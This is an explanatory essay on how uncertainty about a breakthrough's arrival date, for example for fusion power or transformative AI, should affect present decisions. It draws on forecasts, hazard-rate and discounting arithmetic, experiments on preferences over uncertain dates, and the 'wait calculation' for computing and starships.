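# How the timing of a future technological breakthrough affects present decisions

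## What does a forecast of a breakthrough say?

People often make decisions expecting a new technology to change the outcome. A patient may put off an operation because a better one is on the way, a government may need to replace its encryption before quantum computers can break it, and a student may train for a profession that artificial intelligence (AI) could take over. People often agree that the technology will come but disagree, sometimes by decades, about when. How much that disagreement should change what they do now is a question for forecasting, economics and decision theory. People currently argue most about AI, but older technologies show the structure of the problem more clearly.

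Researchers have expected fusion power stations for decades, and a running joke has it that fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke against 45 texts published between 1985 and 2022. They put fusion at 19.3 years away thirty years before they wrote, 28.3 years away twenty years before, 27.8 years away ten years before, and 17.8 years away at the time of writing. They conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating. But adding each figure to its year gives expected dates of roughly 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date moved almost three decades later over the first twenty years and did not change over the last ten. These figures are also unreliable, because they include texts that merely repeated the joke, counted as estimates at whatever number the joke contained. Takeda is also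 chief strategist of a fusion start-up, as he discloses in Gizmodo.

Fusion companies are more hopeful, but their answers are no easier to interpret. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71% of 56 firms expect a first plant to deliver commercial electricity "by the 2030s" (presumably before 2040, though it could mean before 2030), and describes this as growing confidence since 2021. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* gives the share as 84% in the previous round of the same survey, so confidence seems to have fallen over the last year.

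The forecast "Fusion is 18 years away" combines four questions: whether fusion power will ever work, when it will first work, how abruptly it will then improve, and how long it will take to spread. Takeda and his co-authors separated some of these by dating the first plant that feeds the grid separately from the first commercial plant. Researchers were least confident about the grid plant in 2006, when they put it 29.2 years away, and about the commercial plant in 2001, when they put it 53 years away. Two physicists whose dates differ by twenty years may agree about the physics but be dating different milestones.

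How abruptly a technology improves matters little for fusion, where each plant takes years to build, but a great deal for AI, because AI systems can do some of the work of improving AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts separately when machines would reach a high level of intelligence and how fast development would proceed from there. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI research may be automated before most other work, since it is digital and has clear measures of success, and that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". If that happened, progress could be steady up to the arrival date and much faster after it.

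Electricity is the usual precedent for how long a technology takes to spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. It contrasts this with ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within two months. The comparison is uneven, because it sets the time before productivity rose against the speed at which people tried a product, but it does show that software avoids some of the delays that held up electric motors.

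People who disagree about AI's economic effects may disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow from it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. It found that 91% of the staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. But in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups differ more about what AI will soon be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

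### Which event the date belongs to

From here on, *arrival date* means the date on which a stated capability first exists, rather than the date it comes into wide use. At first, the capability may exist only inside the laboratory that built it. The arrival date depends heavily on how the capability is defined, and definitions vary for AI.

*AI timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress.

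Forecasters define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. OpenAI's charter, as Sarma and colleagues summarise it, defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework by Google DeepMind researchers, covers all human cognitive capabilities. A system with poor long-term memory might one day do most paid work and still not count as AGI under the last two definitions.

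In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, although none of them will be able to say exactly when they entered it. He thinks the concept was more useful when AGI was further away, and he prefers to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, because most plans should have produced their benefits by then.

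Surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts show how much a forecast can depend on wording. Some respondents estimate the date of "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round, the even-odds date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026, in Hungarian).

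An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 56 years later, even though both answers come from the same profession and the questions look nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the definition requires only that the machines *could be built*. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, but think that differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Comparing two people's AGI dates is of little use without knowing what each of them was asked.

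### The arrival distribution

With the event fixed, a forecast consists of probabilities: one for each possible arrival date, and one for "never". Together they form the *arrival distribution*. Let F(t) be the probability that the breakthrough has arrived within t years from now. Then

F(t) = p × G(t)

where p is the chance that it ever comes, and G(t) is the chance that it has come within t years if it comes at all. G eventually climbs to 1, while F never gets above p.

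Some questionnaires use this split. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, respondents first say whether AI will lead to machines that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only those who answer yes then say when, so their dates describe G. The median AGI date in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is also conditional, in this case on AGI arriving before 2100. If p is 0.8, F reaches one half only when G reaches 0.625, so the unconditional median is later than the conditional one. If p is below one half, F has no median.

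A forecaster can state F by choosing a year and giving the probability of arrival by then, or by choosing a probability and giving the date by which arrival has that probability, called a *quantile date*. The median is the 50% quantile date. Both ways describe the same curve, so the answers should agree, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years.

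The *hazard rate* is the chance that the breakthrough arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet:

h(t) = [F(t + 1) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

In the simplest case, a breakthrough is certain to come (p = 1) and has a hazard of 10% every year. The chance of still waiting after t years is 0.9^t, which drops below one half in the seventh year, so the median wait is about 7 years. The mean wait is 1/0.1, or 10 years. The mean is longer because there is a 12% chance that nothing has happened after twenty years, and such long waits raise the mean without moving the median. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore give different answers, "seven years" if one reports the median and "ten" if the other reports the mean.

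Real forecasts of AI are usually more lopsided than this. Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10% to the 90% quantile, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. No single one of these numbers is the whole forecast, and someone who hears only "2028" hears a date that Kokotajlo thinks is probably too early.

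### What a year without arrival teaches

A forecast date that keeps receding is weak evidence that the forecasters were foolish. Suppose again that the hazard is 10% a year and that arrival is certain. If ten years pass without the breakthrough, the expected wait is still ten years, and the median is still about seven. A forecaster with these beliefs could say "ten years away" both today and a decade from now without making a mistake either time. Likewise, a constant hazard of about 3% a year would lead to a forecast of "always 30 years away".

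Nobody knows a breakthrough's hazard rate (the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already), so years without one are evidence that the technology is harder than it looked. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 20% or 5% a year. Ten years without a breakthrough have a 60% chance of happening under the low rate but only an 11% chance under the high one, so after those years the forecaster should give the high rate only a 15% chance. The expected wait grows from 12.5 years to almost 18. If the forecaster had known the rate and it was constant, the expected wait would not have changed.

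Doubt about whether the breakthrough will ever come is the extreme version, in which one of the candidate hazard rates is zero. After t empty years, Bayes' rule gives a new value for p:

p′ = p × (1 − G(t)) / (1 − p × G(t))

If a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 90% chance of ever arriving (p = 0.9) and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance of arriving within ten years (G(10) = 0.5), then ten years without it should lower the chance that it ever arrives from 90% to about 82%. The drop is small because the forecaster expected half of the possible arrivals to come after year ten. With the same p but G(10) = 0.9, the chance would fall to about 47%. The more confident a forecaster was that the breakthrough would come early, the more each year without it should lower the chance that it ever comes.

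People find this hard to keep straight because two probabilities can move in opposite directions. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked through the case of a letter that is in a desk with 80% probability and, if so, is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. Their formulas give these values:

| Drawers searched in vain | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
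|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer should make the searcher less confident that the desk holds what they are looking for, but more hopeful about the next drawer. In the 2011 forum post *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, someone asked a similar question about AI: if the chance of AI in the coming decade keeps rising as technology improves, when should continued failure start to lower it? A reply pointed to the hope function. The desk is an imperfect model, however, because research has no last drawer. With p = 0.9 and a constant 10% annual hazard if the breakthrough does come, ten years without it also lower the chance that it arrives in the next year, from 9% to 7.6%. Whether near-term hope should rise depends on the shape of G, which is usually what people are arguing about.

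Falk and her co-authors also discuss Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl. If someone starts with p = 1, no number of failed searches can lower that probability. Forecasters who call a breakthrough inevitable are in the same position, and it would be fair to ask them what they would accept as a sign that they were wrong.

This arithmetic assumes that forecasters learn nothing as the years pass except that the breakthrough hasn't happened. In practice, they also see how the technology is progressing. No machine outperformed people at every task between 2016 and 2024, yet Portfolio reports that the date by which AI researchers gave even odds of this happening moved earlier, from 2061 to 2042. The progress they saw evidently outweighed the eight years without the breakthrough.

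### Lead time and payback time

Whether a given date is near or far depends on what someone wants to finish before it. The two relevant periods are *lead time*, the time from starting a measure until it takes effect, and *payback time*, the time an investment takes to recover its cost.

A measure that takes L years to have an effect comes too late with probability F(L), the chance that the breakthrough arrives within L years. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including planning, writing, publisher's delays and a year or more for readers to take it up. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book begun now would have roughly a 4 in 5 chance of being in time. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, that chance would be 59%. The same calculation applies to investments whose returns would end when the breakthrough arrives.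 At the 10% hazard, an investment that needs seven years to recover its cost has a slightly less than even chance of doing so.

The comparison also has to use the event that affects the decision. A gas-fired power station has to recover its cost before fusion power is cheap and common, not before the first fusion plant feeds the grid. A safeguard against dangerous AI capabilities may have to be ready when the capability first exists, before any product contains it. Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction. They would tie safety and security measures to what AI systems can do, and base labour and education policy on observed economic effects, which gives policymakers in those areas more time to watch and adjust.

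## If the outcome is certain, why does the interval matter?

Even if a breakthrough is certain to come, most decisions depend on whether it is one year away or three hundred. Many people who expect a breakthrough regard it as inevitable and treat its date as a detail. In the notation F(t) = p × G(t), they set p, the chance that the breakthrough ever comes, to 1. This does not constrain G, which describes when it comes.

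### The argument for inevitability

The argument usually has three premises:

1. The laws of physics permit the technology.
2. Someone will always have a motive to build it.
3. No ban on it will last.

If all three are true, someone will eventually build it. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) states this more carefully as the Technological Completion Conjecture. He suggests that if scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He names two ways this could be false, even for technologies that are physically possible. A technology might be so difficult that no amount of work ever produces it, or people might be able to develop it and never do so, even while research continues.

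We learn almost nothing from the conjecture about when a capability will arrive. Bostrom allows that funding one line of research rather than another can bring some capabilities sooner. But he thinks neglect cannot keep a capability away for good, because better instruments and understanding should eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. He adds that distant events can be easier to predict than near ones. It may be hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five hours. This comparison slightly overstates what technology forecasters can know, since we know how long her journey takes because other people have made it.

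In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also rely on the idea that outcomes are easier to predict than their dates. The title is a conditional, however, and doesn't imply that anyone will build superhuman AI. In a review of the book titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) considers even the conditional unsettled.

People who believe that someone will always step in can point to the history of simultaneous discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who applied for telephone patents at nearly the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed almost 150 discoveries that several people had made independently. These cases suggest that if one inventor had given up, another would have produced the same thing soon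 afterwards.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) did much to promote the idea that discoveries are inevitable, but he attached conditions to it. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are looking at the problem. Historians usually know who succeeded but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make success likely within a given time. If funders cut the number of researchers, a discovery could become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". Merton describes a genius as someone whose discoveries a group of other scientists would eventually have made between them, so losing that person would delay the discoveries without preventing them.

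Merton also held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones made only once are the cases that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes this claim and gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left discoveries unknown at his death, many of which other scientists later repeated. But if a discovery made only once still counts as a potential multiple, it is hard to see what could refute the hypothesis. Merton himself called it "apparently incorrigible". *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes that passage, then proposes looking at individual theorems instead.

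More recent data support Merton's view that multiples are common, but make it harder to generalise from them. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) uses citation records to find papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, and counts these as multiple discoveries. It concludes that breakthroughs are typically multiple, but also that the discoveries are not independent events. The number of discoverers follows a power law, in which a few discoveries have very many discoverers and most have few. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular breakthrough has many people close behind it. Every collection of this kind also leaves out the things that nobody has discovered, which would count against inevitability.

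People can also take a long time to act on a strong motive. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that Alexander Fleming saw the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, such as human cloning, which countries barely pursue even though they have no explicit agreement against it. She adds that nobody would have an economic reason to build a kind of AI that would clearly be disastrous for its builder, though someone might still build it by mistake.

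The organisation that published Grace's essay keeps a longer list of such cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has three that its researchers have investigated:

| Technology | Who held back | Since | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | International organisations and large countries | 1974 (first proposals) or 2006 (when scientists broke a taboo on the subject) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
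| Nuclear power | Some countries | 1964, 1987 or 2011, depending on the country | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | 1974 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 |

The estimates are very rough, and AI Impacts marks the rest of its list, from airships to nuclear explosives in construction, as uninvestigated. Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint and says many need much more analysis. In a passage quoted in *List #1*, a forum post about stopping AGI development, he argues that people probably underestimate how often restraint happens because undeployed technologies are hard to study. He may well be right, but a list of cases of restraint can't show how often bans succeed without a matching list of failed bans.

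These cases show that restraint can last for decades, but none proves that a ban can last forever. The oldest in the table is about sixty years old, and some countries abstained from nuclear power while others built reactors. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterial infection, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Even if every ban eventually ends, a ban may outlast any period that a government or a company plans for.

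### What a benefit or an income is worth if the date is known

The simplest way to put a number on the interval is to discount. A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a later benefit or cost counts for less than the same one today. For money, the usual reason is that a sum invested now grows in the meantime. At a rate r, a benefit t years away is worth this fraction of its value today:

e^(−rt)

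At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit that arrives in one year is worth 97% of what it would be worth if it arrived today, one that arrives in ten years 74%, and one that arrives in fifty years 22%. Even though all three are certain, a buyer should pay more than four times as much for the first as for the last.

Some people object to discounting when the benefit is a life saved rather than a sum of money. But the date matters even at a discount rate of zero if a benefit would recur every year. Grace puts deaths from strep A at 500,000 a year worldwide. If a vaccine could have prevented them all, each year of delay would have cost 500,000 lives, however certain it was that the vaccine would come eventually. (The real figure would be lower, since the trials might have failed and no vaccine reaches everyone.)

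A breakthrough can also end an income. Take an asset that pays b a year until a new technology makes it obsolete, such as a patent or a specialised factory. Suppose that the hazard rate, h, is constant. The chance that the asset is still paying after t years is then about e^(−ht). Each year's payment has to be multiplied by that chance as well as by the discount factor, which gives e^(−(r + h)t). Adding up the payments over all future years gives the value of the asset:

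b / (r + h)

The hazard therefore works exactly like an addition to the discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, the asset is worth about 33b with no hazard, 20b with a 2% hazard, and less than 8b with a 10% hazard. With either hazard, the breakthrough is certain to come eventually and make the asset worthless. The asset is worth less than half as much under the 10% hazard as under the 2% hazard only because the breakthrough is likely to come sooner.

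Someone who refuses to discount future benefits merely because they come later still has to allow for the hazard. With r at zero and a 10% hazard, the asset is worth 10b. But the hazard should be added to r only when valuing things that the breakthrough would end. A new kind of battery might make a factory for the old kind worthless without reducing the value of the land underneath it.

### Two inferences that leave out the interval

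An inevitable breakthrough makes present efforts pointless only if it will come before their benefits can justify them. People who argue that nothing done now matters because a breakthrough is inevitable are assuming this. The assumption might be true of a factory that will be obsolete next month, but it is false of the asset with the 10% hazard, which is still worth nearly eight years of income and so is worth buying for five years' income.

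It also depends on the premise that present efforts can't change what happens when the breakthrough comes. But Bostrom writes that even if people eventually obtain every important capability, the results may depend on the order in which they develop the technologies and on the laws and culture at the time. A government that can't prevent a technology may still be able to put regulations in place before it arrives.

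The same mistake appears in arguments against delay. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI often treat a delay that can't be permanent as if it had no length. Suppose that a technology would do 100 units of harm if it came today, and that a ban on it has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. The ban is certain to fail eventually, but it lasts fifty years on average. At a 3% discount rate, the expected harm falls from 100 to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.03) of that, or 40. The ban would therefore achieve 60% of what a permanent one would, before counting its downsides. Whether anyone could or should enforce such a ban on AI is a separate question. In Verfassungsblog, Maas asks whether delaying powerful but risky technologies would be viable.

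When to start preparing for an inevitable breakthrough depends on how far away it is, although some people conclude that inevitability is reason enough to act at once. Suppose that a safeguard costs 100 and takes ten years to build. If the breakthrough will certainly come in ten years, work has to start today. If it will certainly come in fifty, work can wait forty years, and at a 3% discount rate the cost then is equivalent to about 30 today. The other 70 could go to something more urgent, and engineers in forty years' time may know how to build a better safeguard. Acting at once makes sense only if the time left is no longer than the work requires, or if waiting has some other drawback, such as the risk of being wrong about the date.

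Knowing that a harm is certain to come adds little to the urgency of preventing it. Suppose one harm is sure to occur in a hundred years, while another of equal size has a 50% chance of occurring in ten years and otherwise never will. At a 3% discount rate, preventing the first is worth 5% of its full size today, and preventing the second is worth 37%. Someone deciding which to work on first would learn more by asking what could happen in the next ten years than by asking whether either harm is inevitable.

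### Lotteries over dates

So far the date has been either known or described by a constant hazard. Economists isolate the effect of an uncertain date with a *time lottery*, in which the prize is fixed and only the date is random. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) defines this as a payment that comes at an earlier date with probability p and at a later date otherwise. The natural comparison is the same payment made with certainty on the average date.

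Take a benefit with an even chance of coming in year 1 or year 19, and compare it with one that is certain to come in year 10. The average wait is ten years in both cases. At a 5% discount rate:

| | Value today |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.95 |
| Year 19 | 0.39 |
| Even chance of year 1 or year 19 | 0.67 |
| Year 10 for certain | 0.61 |

The lottery is worth more than the certain date. Moving the benefit from year 10 to year 1 adds 0.34 to its value, while moving it from year 10 to year 19 subtracts only 0.22, because discounting has already removed much of the benefit's value by year 10. A person who discounts this way should therefore prefer an uncertain date to a certain date equal to its average.

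The ranking reverses if the breakthrough is harmful. The discounted harm is 0.67 under the lottery and 0.61 under the certain date, so the same person should prefer the certain date of year 10. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about whether an uncertain date is better than a certain one, if one expects the breakthrough to be good and the other expects it to be bad.

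The owner of the threatened asset is in the second position, because the breakthrough harms them. With a 10% annual hazard, the average wait is ten years and the asset is worth 7.7b at a 3% discount rate, where b is a year's income. If the breakthrough were certain to come in exactly ten years, the asset would be worth 8.6b. The owner loses 0.9b, almost a year's income, only because the date is uncertain.

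The preference for uncertain dates doesn't depend on impatience. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) derives it from the risk of losing the reward while waiting. If q is the chance that a promised reward survives each year, a reward due in year n is worth qⁿ of its full value. With an even chance of coming a year earlier or a year later, it is worth more than that by

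q^(n−1) × (1 − q)² / 2

which is positive whenever there is any risk of loss. The paper proves the same for unequal odds, as long as the certain date is the average of the possible ones.

Replacing an arrival distribution with its mean can misstate the present value of a breakthrough. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit with a constant 10% annual hazard of arriving is worth 0.67 of its value on arrival, the same as a benefit certain to arrive in about eight years. A planner who used the mean wait of ten years instead would undervalue the benefit by about 9%, and would underestimate a harm with the same timing by the same proportion.

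The spread shouldn't matter to someone who faces the same choice over and over, with each wait starting when the last one ends. Both options then pay out once every ten years on average, so the person's wealth grows equally fast either way, leaving interest aside. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* analyses choices through growth rates of this kind rather than discounting. But repetition is a strange assumption for transformative AI, which would arrive only once.

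### What people choose in experiments

In three experiments, Onay and Öncüler (2007), in *Intertemporal choice under timing risk*, found that the discounting model predicted people's choices poorly. Participants disliked uncertain dates. Ikink, Roelofs and Figner (2023), who credit this finding to both Onay and Öncüler and a 2019 study by Dai and colleagues, illustrate it with a choice between a certain delay of 6 months and an even chance of waiting 1 or 11 months. People tended to prefer the certain delay.

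Onay and Öncüler also found that people's weighting of dates is "rank-dependent", meaning that the weight they give a date depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible dates. Someone might treat a 50% chance of the latest date as if it were 60%. This helps to explain the result and shows how fragile it is. At a 5% discount rate, an even chance of receiving $100 in 1 or 11 months is worth only about 2 cents more than receiving it in 6 months for certain. A person who gave the late date a weight of 51% rather than 50% would already prefer the certain date. In the choice between year 1 or 19 and a certain year 10, the weight would have to rise above 61%. So an aversion to uncertain dates that is strong enough to change someone's choice over months might not be strong enough over decades.

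In an experiment by DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), reported in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, participants chose between certain and uncertain payment dates. They collected real money from the laboratory when the date came, for example $15 after two weeks. Almost all of them violated the prediction that people should prefer uncertain payment dates to certain ones. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) reports that, across five choices, 2.9% of participants always took the uncertain date, 12.4% always took the certain one, and 84.7% did some of each.

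These numbers are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because "always" is a demanding test. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five choices would take the uncertain date every time with a probability of 1 in 32, or 3.1%, which is almost exactly the share who did. With delays of weeks, a patient person who follows the model has so little at stake that a coin toss would be reasonable. But chance can't easily explain the share who always took the certain date, which is about four times as large. Some people do seem to dislike uncertain dates, and an experiment by Ebert (2021), which *Monotone additive statistics* also describes, found both people who seek this kind of risk and people who avoid it.

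It is harder to settle whether such people are making a mistake, but a dislike of uncertain dates is not irrational in itself. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, in a very broad class of models, anyone who prefers the certain date even once must also violate a principle called stochastic impatience. Suppose one coin toss pays either a large prize soon or a small prize late, and another pays either the large prize late or the small prize soon. Someone who satisfies the principle prefers the first toss, which seems sensible. But DeJarnette and colleagues also show that models outside this class can keep the principle and still allow a preference for certain dates. *Monotone additive statistics* likewise describes preferences that avoid risk over dates but are consistent in another way, because adding the same delay to both options never changes the choice.

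The interval also matters for a practical reason that the simple model leaves out. The value of 0.67 is calculated as if people only wait, but someone who expects a breakthrough can usually prepare. Suppose a safeguard costs 100 and takes a year to build. If the breakthrough is certain to come in year 10, work can begin in year 9, at a cost equivalent to 64 today at a 5% discount rate. If it is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 19, anyone who wants to be sure of being ready has to pay the full 100 now.

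## When is it better to wait for a coming technology than to act with today's?

Someone with a long task and fast-improving tools can sometimes finish sooner by starting later. A calculation that takes ten years on today's computer might take less than two on a computer bought four years from now, so a person who waits would finish within six years.

### The wait calculation

Let T0 be the time a task takes with today's tools, and let the time needed fall at a constant rate g. Someone who waits t years and then starts will finish after

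t + T0 × e^(−gt)

Waiting one more month costs a month and shortens the task by g times its current length. The wait is worth it as long as the saving is larger than the cost, which is true whenever the task would still take longer than 1/g. So if T0 is below 1/g, the person should start at once. If it is above, the best moment to start is when the task would take exactly 1/g. That moment comes after ln(g × T0)/g years, and the total time, waiting included, is

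[1 + ln(g × T0)] / g

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked this out for computers in a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They used the version of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If g is the continuous growth rate of that power, 1/g is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. A calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's computer therefore finishes soonest if it starts now. One that would take 41.2 months finishes soonest if it is delayed by a year, after which it takes 26 months on a new machine.

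The year of waiting brings the result forward by only 3.25 months, because the task is just above the threshold. Waiting saves far more time on much longer tasks. A calculation that would take a century on today's machine is best started after about eight years, and would finish two years after that.

Hindsight can easily make the case for waiting look stronger than it was. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, recalled running a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982. By the formula, he was right to start then, because a year is less than 26 months. He took encouragement to wait from the fact that his $400 home computer could later have done the job in under two hours, but waiting for that computer would have delayed his answer by many years.

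### Starships

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the calculation to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. He described an "incentive trap", in which people may keep putting off a voyage because they expect a later, faster ship to overtake them. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 science fiction story "Far Centaurus", travellers arrive after 500 years to find that people who left later have already settled there. Kennedy showed that travellers can avoid the trap as long as growth is steady, because there is then a departure date that gives the earliest arrival, and nobody who leaves later can overtake a ship that left on that date.

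The growth rate he gives doesn't seem to fit his other figures. At 150 kilometres per second, the starting speed that Centauri Dreams reports, the voyage would take 12,000 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, with growth of 1.4% a year, the best plan is to wait about 635 years and then travel for 145. But if speed grows by 1.4% a year, the formula gives a wait of 368 years and a voyage of 72.

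The two agree if the 1.4% is read as growth in available power. A ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so 1.4% more power gives only about 0.7% more speed. Speed then doubles about every hundred years, the rate Kennedy assumes in a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes. At that rate, the formula gives a wait of about 636 years and a voyage of 144. Kennedy's own example in that passage has a wait of 690 years and a voyage of 100. It illustrates what waiting can achieve but isn't the optimum, since those travellers would arrive about ten years later than the ones who left on the best date.

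Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, reads the 1.4% as growth in speed and gives Kennedy's total as 712 years, which is not what Kennedy reported. More importantly, he disagrees with Kennedy about how fast speeds grow. He finds growth of 4.72% a year, or a doubling every 15 years, from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe in 2015, so 1/g is 21.6 years. If today's fastest ship would take 100 years to reach a star, travellers should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. If it would take less than 21.6 years, they should leave now.

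Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send gram-sized probes to the nearest star system at a fifth of the speed of light, would make the trip in about 20 years. According to Heller, its engineers would have no reason to delay launching a probe that fast to wait for a faster one. The speed of light also limits how much time waiting could save, since no later probe could make the trip in less than 4.3 years.

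The wait depends far more on the assumed growth rate than on the length of the voyage. With Heller's rate, the wait before the 12,000-year trip to Barnard's Star is about 137 years rather than Kennedy's 635. Halving the length of the trip would shorten Heller's wait by only 15 years. Yet nobody can measure the growth rate in advance. Heller doesn't claim that the historical trend will continue, and his series gives a reason for doubt. He dates Voyager 1's speed to 2015, but the probe left Earth in 1977, so its speed is an achievement of the 1970s.

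### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule's most obvious assumption is steady improvement. *Simulations* (2012), which gives physicists the same rule for computing, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. For a ten-year calculation, the best wait is 40 months, which brings the result forward by 54 months if progress continues. If progress stops on the first day and the person still waits 40 months, the result comes 40 months late. On those numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of continued progress is above about 42%. Someone who checks the market every few months would risk much less, because they could start once they saw that improvement had stopped.

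Waiting also makes sense only if somebody else will make the improvement. One person who puts off buying a computer doesn't slow down the industry, but as the same Centauri Dreams reader pointed out, if every buyer did so, there would be no sales to pay for the next generation. Starships are closer to the case where every buyer waits. If a civilisation can learn to build a fast interstellar engine only by building slow ones first, it may be waiting for progress that only its own work could produce.

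The formula also depends only on the finishing date, so it assigns no value to partial results. This is reasonable for a voyage, where being halfway to a star is worth little, but less so for a sky survey or a course of medical treatment, where the first year's work may be useful long before the whole is finished.

But the assumption that does most of the work is that whoever starts is committed to the tools of the starting day. Travellers who have left can't fit a new engine. A person running a calculation can often move it to a new machine, and this changes the answer completely. If the work always runs on the newest tools, someone who starts now finishes after

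ln(1 + g × T0) / g

which is always earlier than the best result from waiting. Any delay only pushes the finish back. With computing power that doubles every 18 months:

| Time needed on today's computer | Best wait if committed to one computer | Finish after that wait | Finish if starting now and always upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | none | 12 months | 10 months |
| 3.4 years | 12 months | 38 months | 25 months |
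| 10 years | 40 months | 66 months | 45 months |
| 100 years | 100 months | 126 months | 100 months |

In the last row, the person who starts now and upgrades has finished by the time the other should begin.

Waiting can reduce the work a project takes even when it doesn't make the project finish sooner. In the 3.4-year case, a person who takes the first year off and then works with constantly improving tools finishes after 30 months instead of 25, but works for only 18 months. Someone who needs the result as soon as possible should start now, but waiting might be reasonable for someone who mainly wants to do less work.

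### Work done with AI

Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick applied the wait calculation to AI in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, an essay written for One Useful Thing while OpenAI's GPT-4 was still the leading model. He had spent years building games to teach people how to innovate and run businesses. One of them, designed with the board game designer Justin Gary, helped teams generate and select ideas, and they often had a dozen or more good ones within an hour. After GPT-4 came out, Mollick set it up to go through similar steps by itself and return a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. He writes that "we could have waited" on this project and on a second one that had taken nearly a decade.

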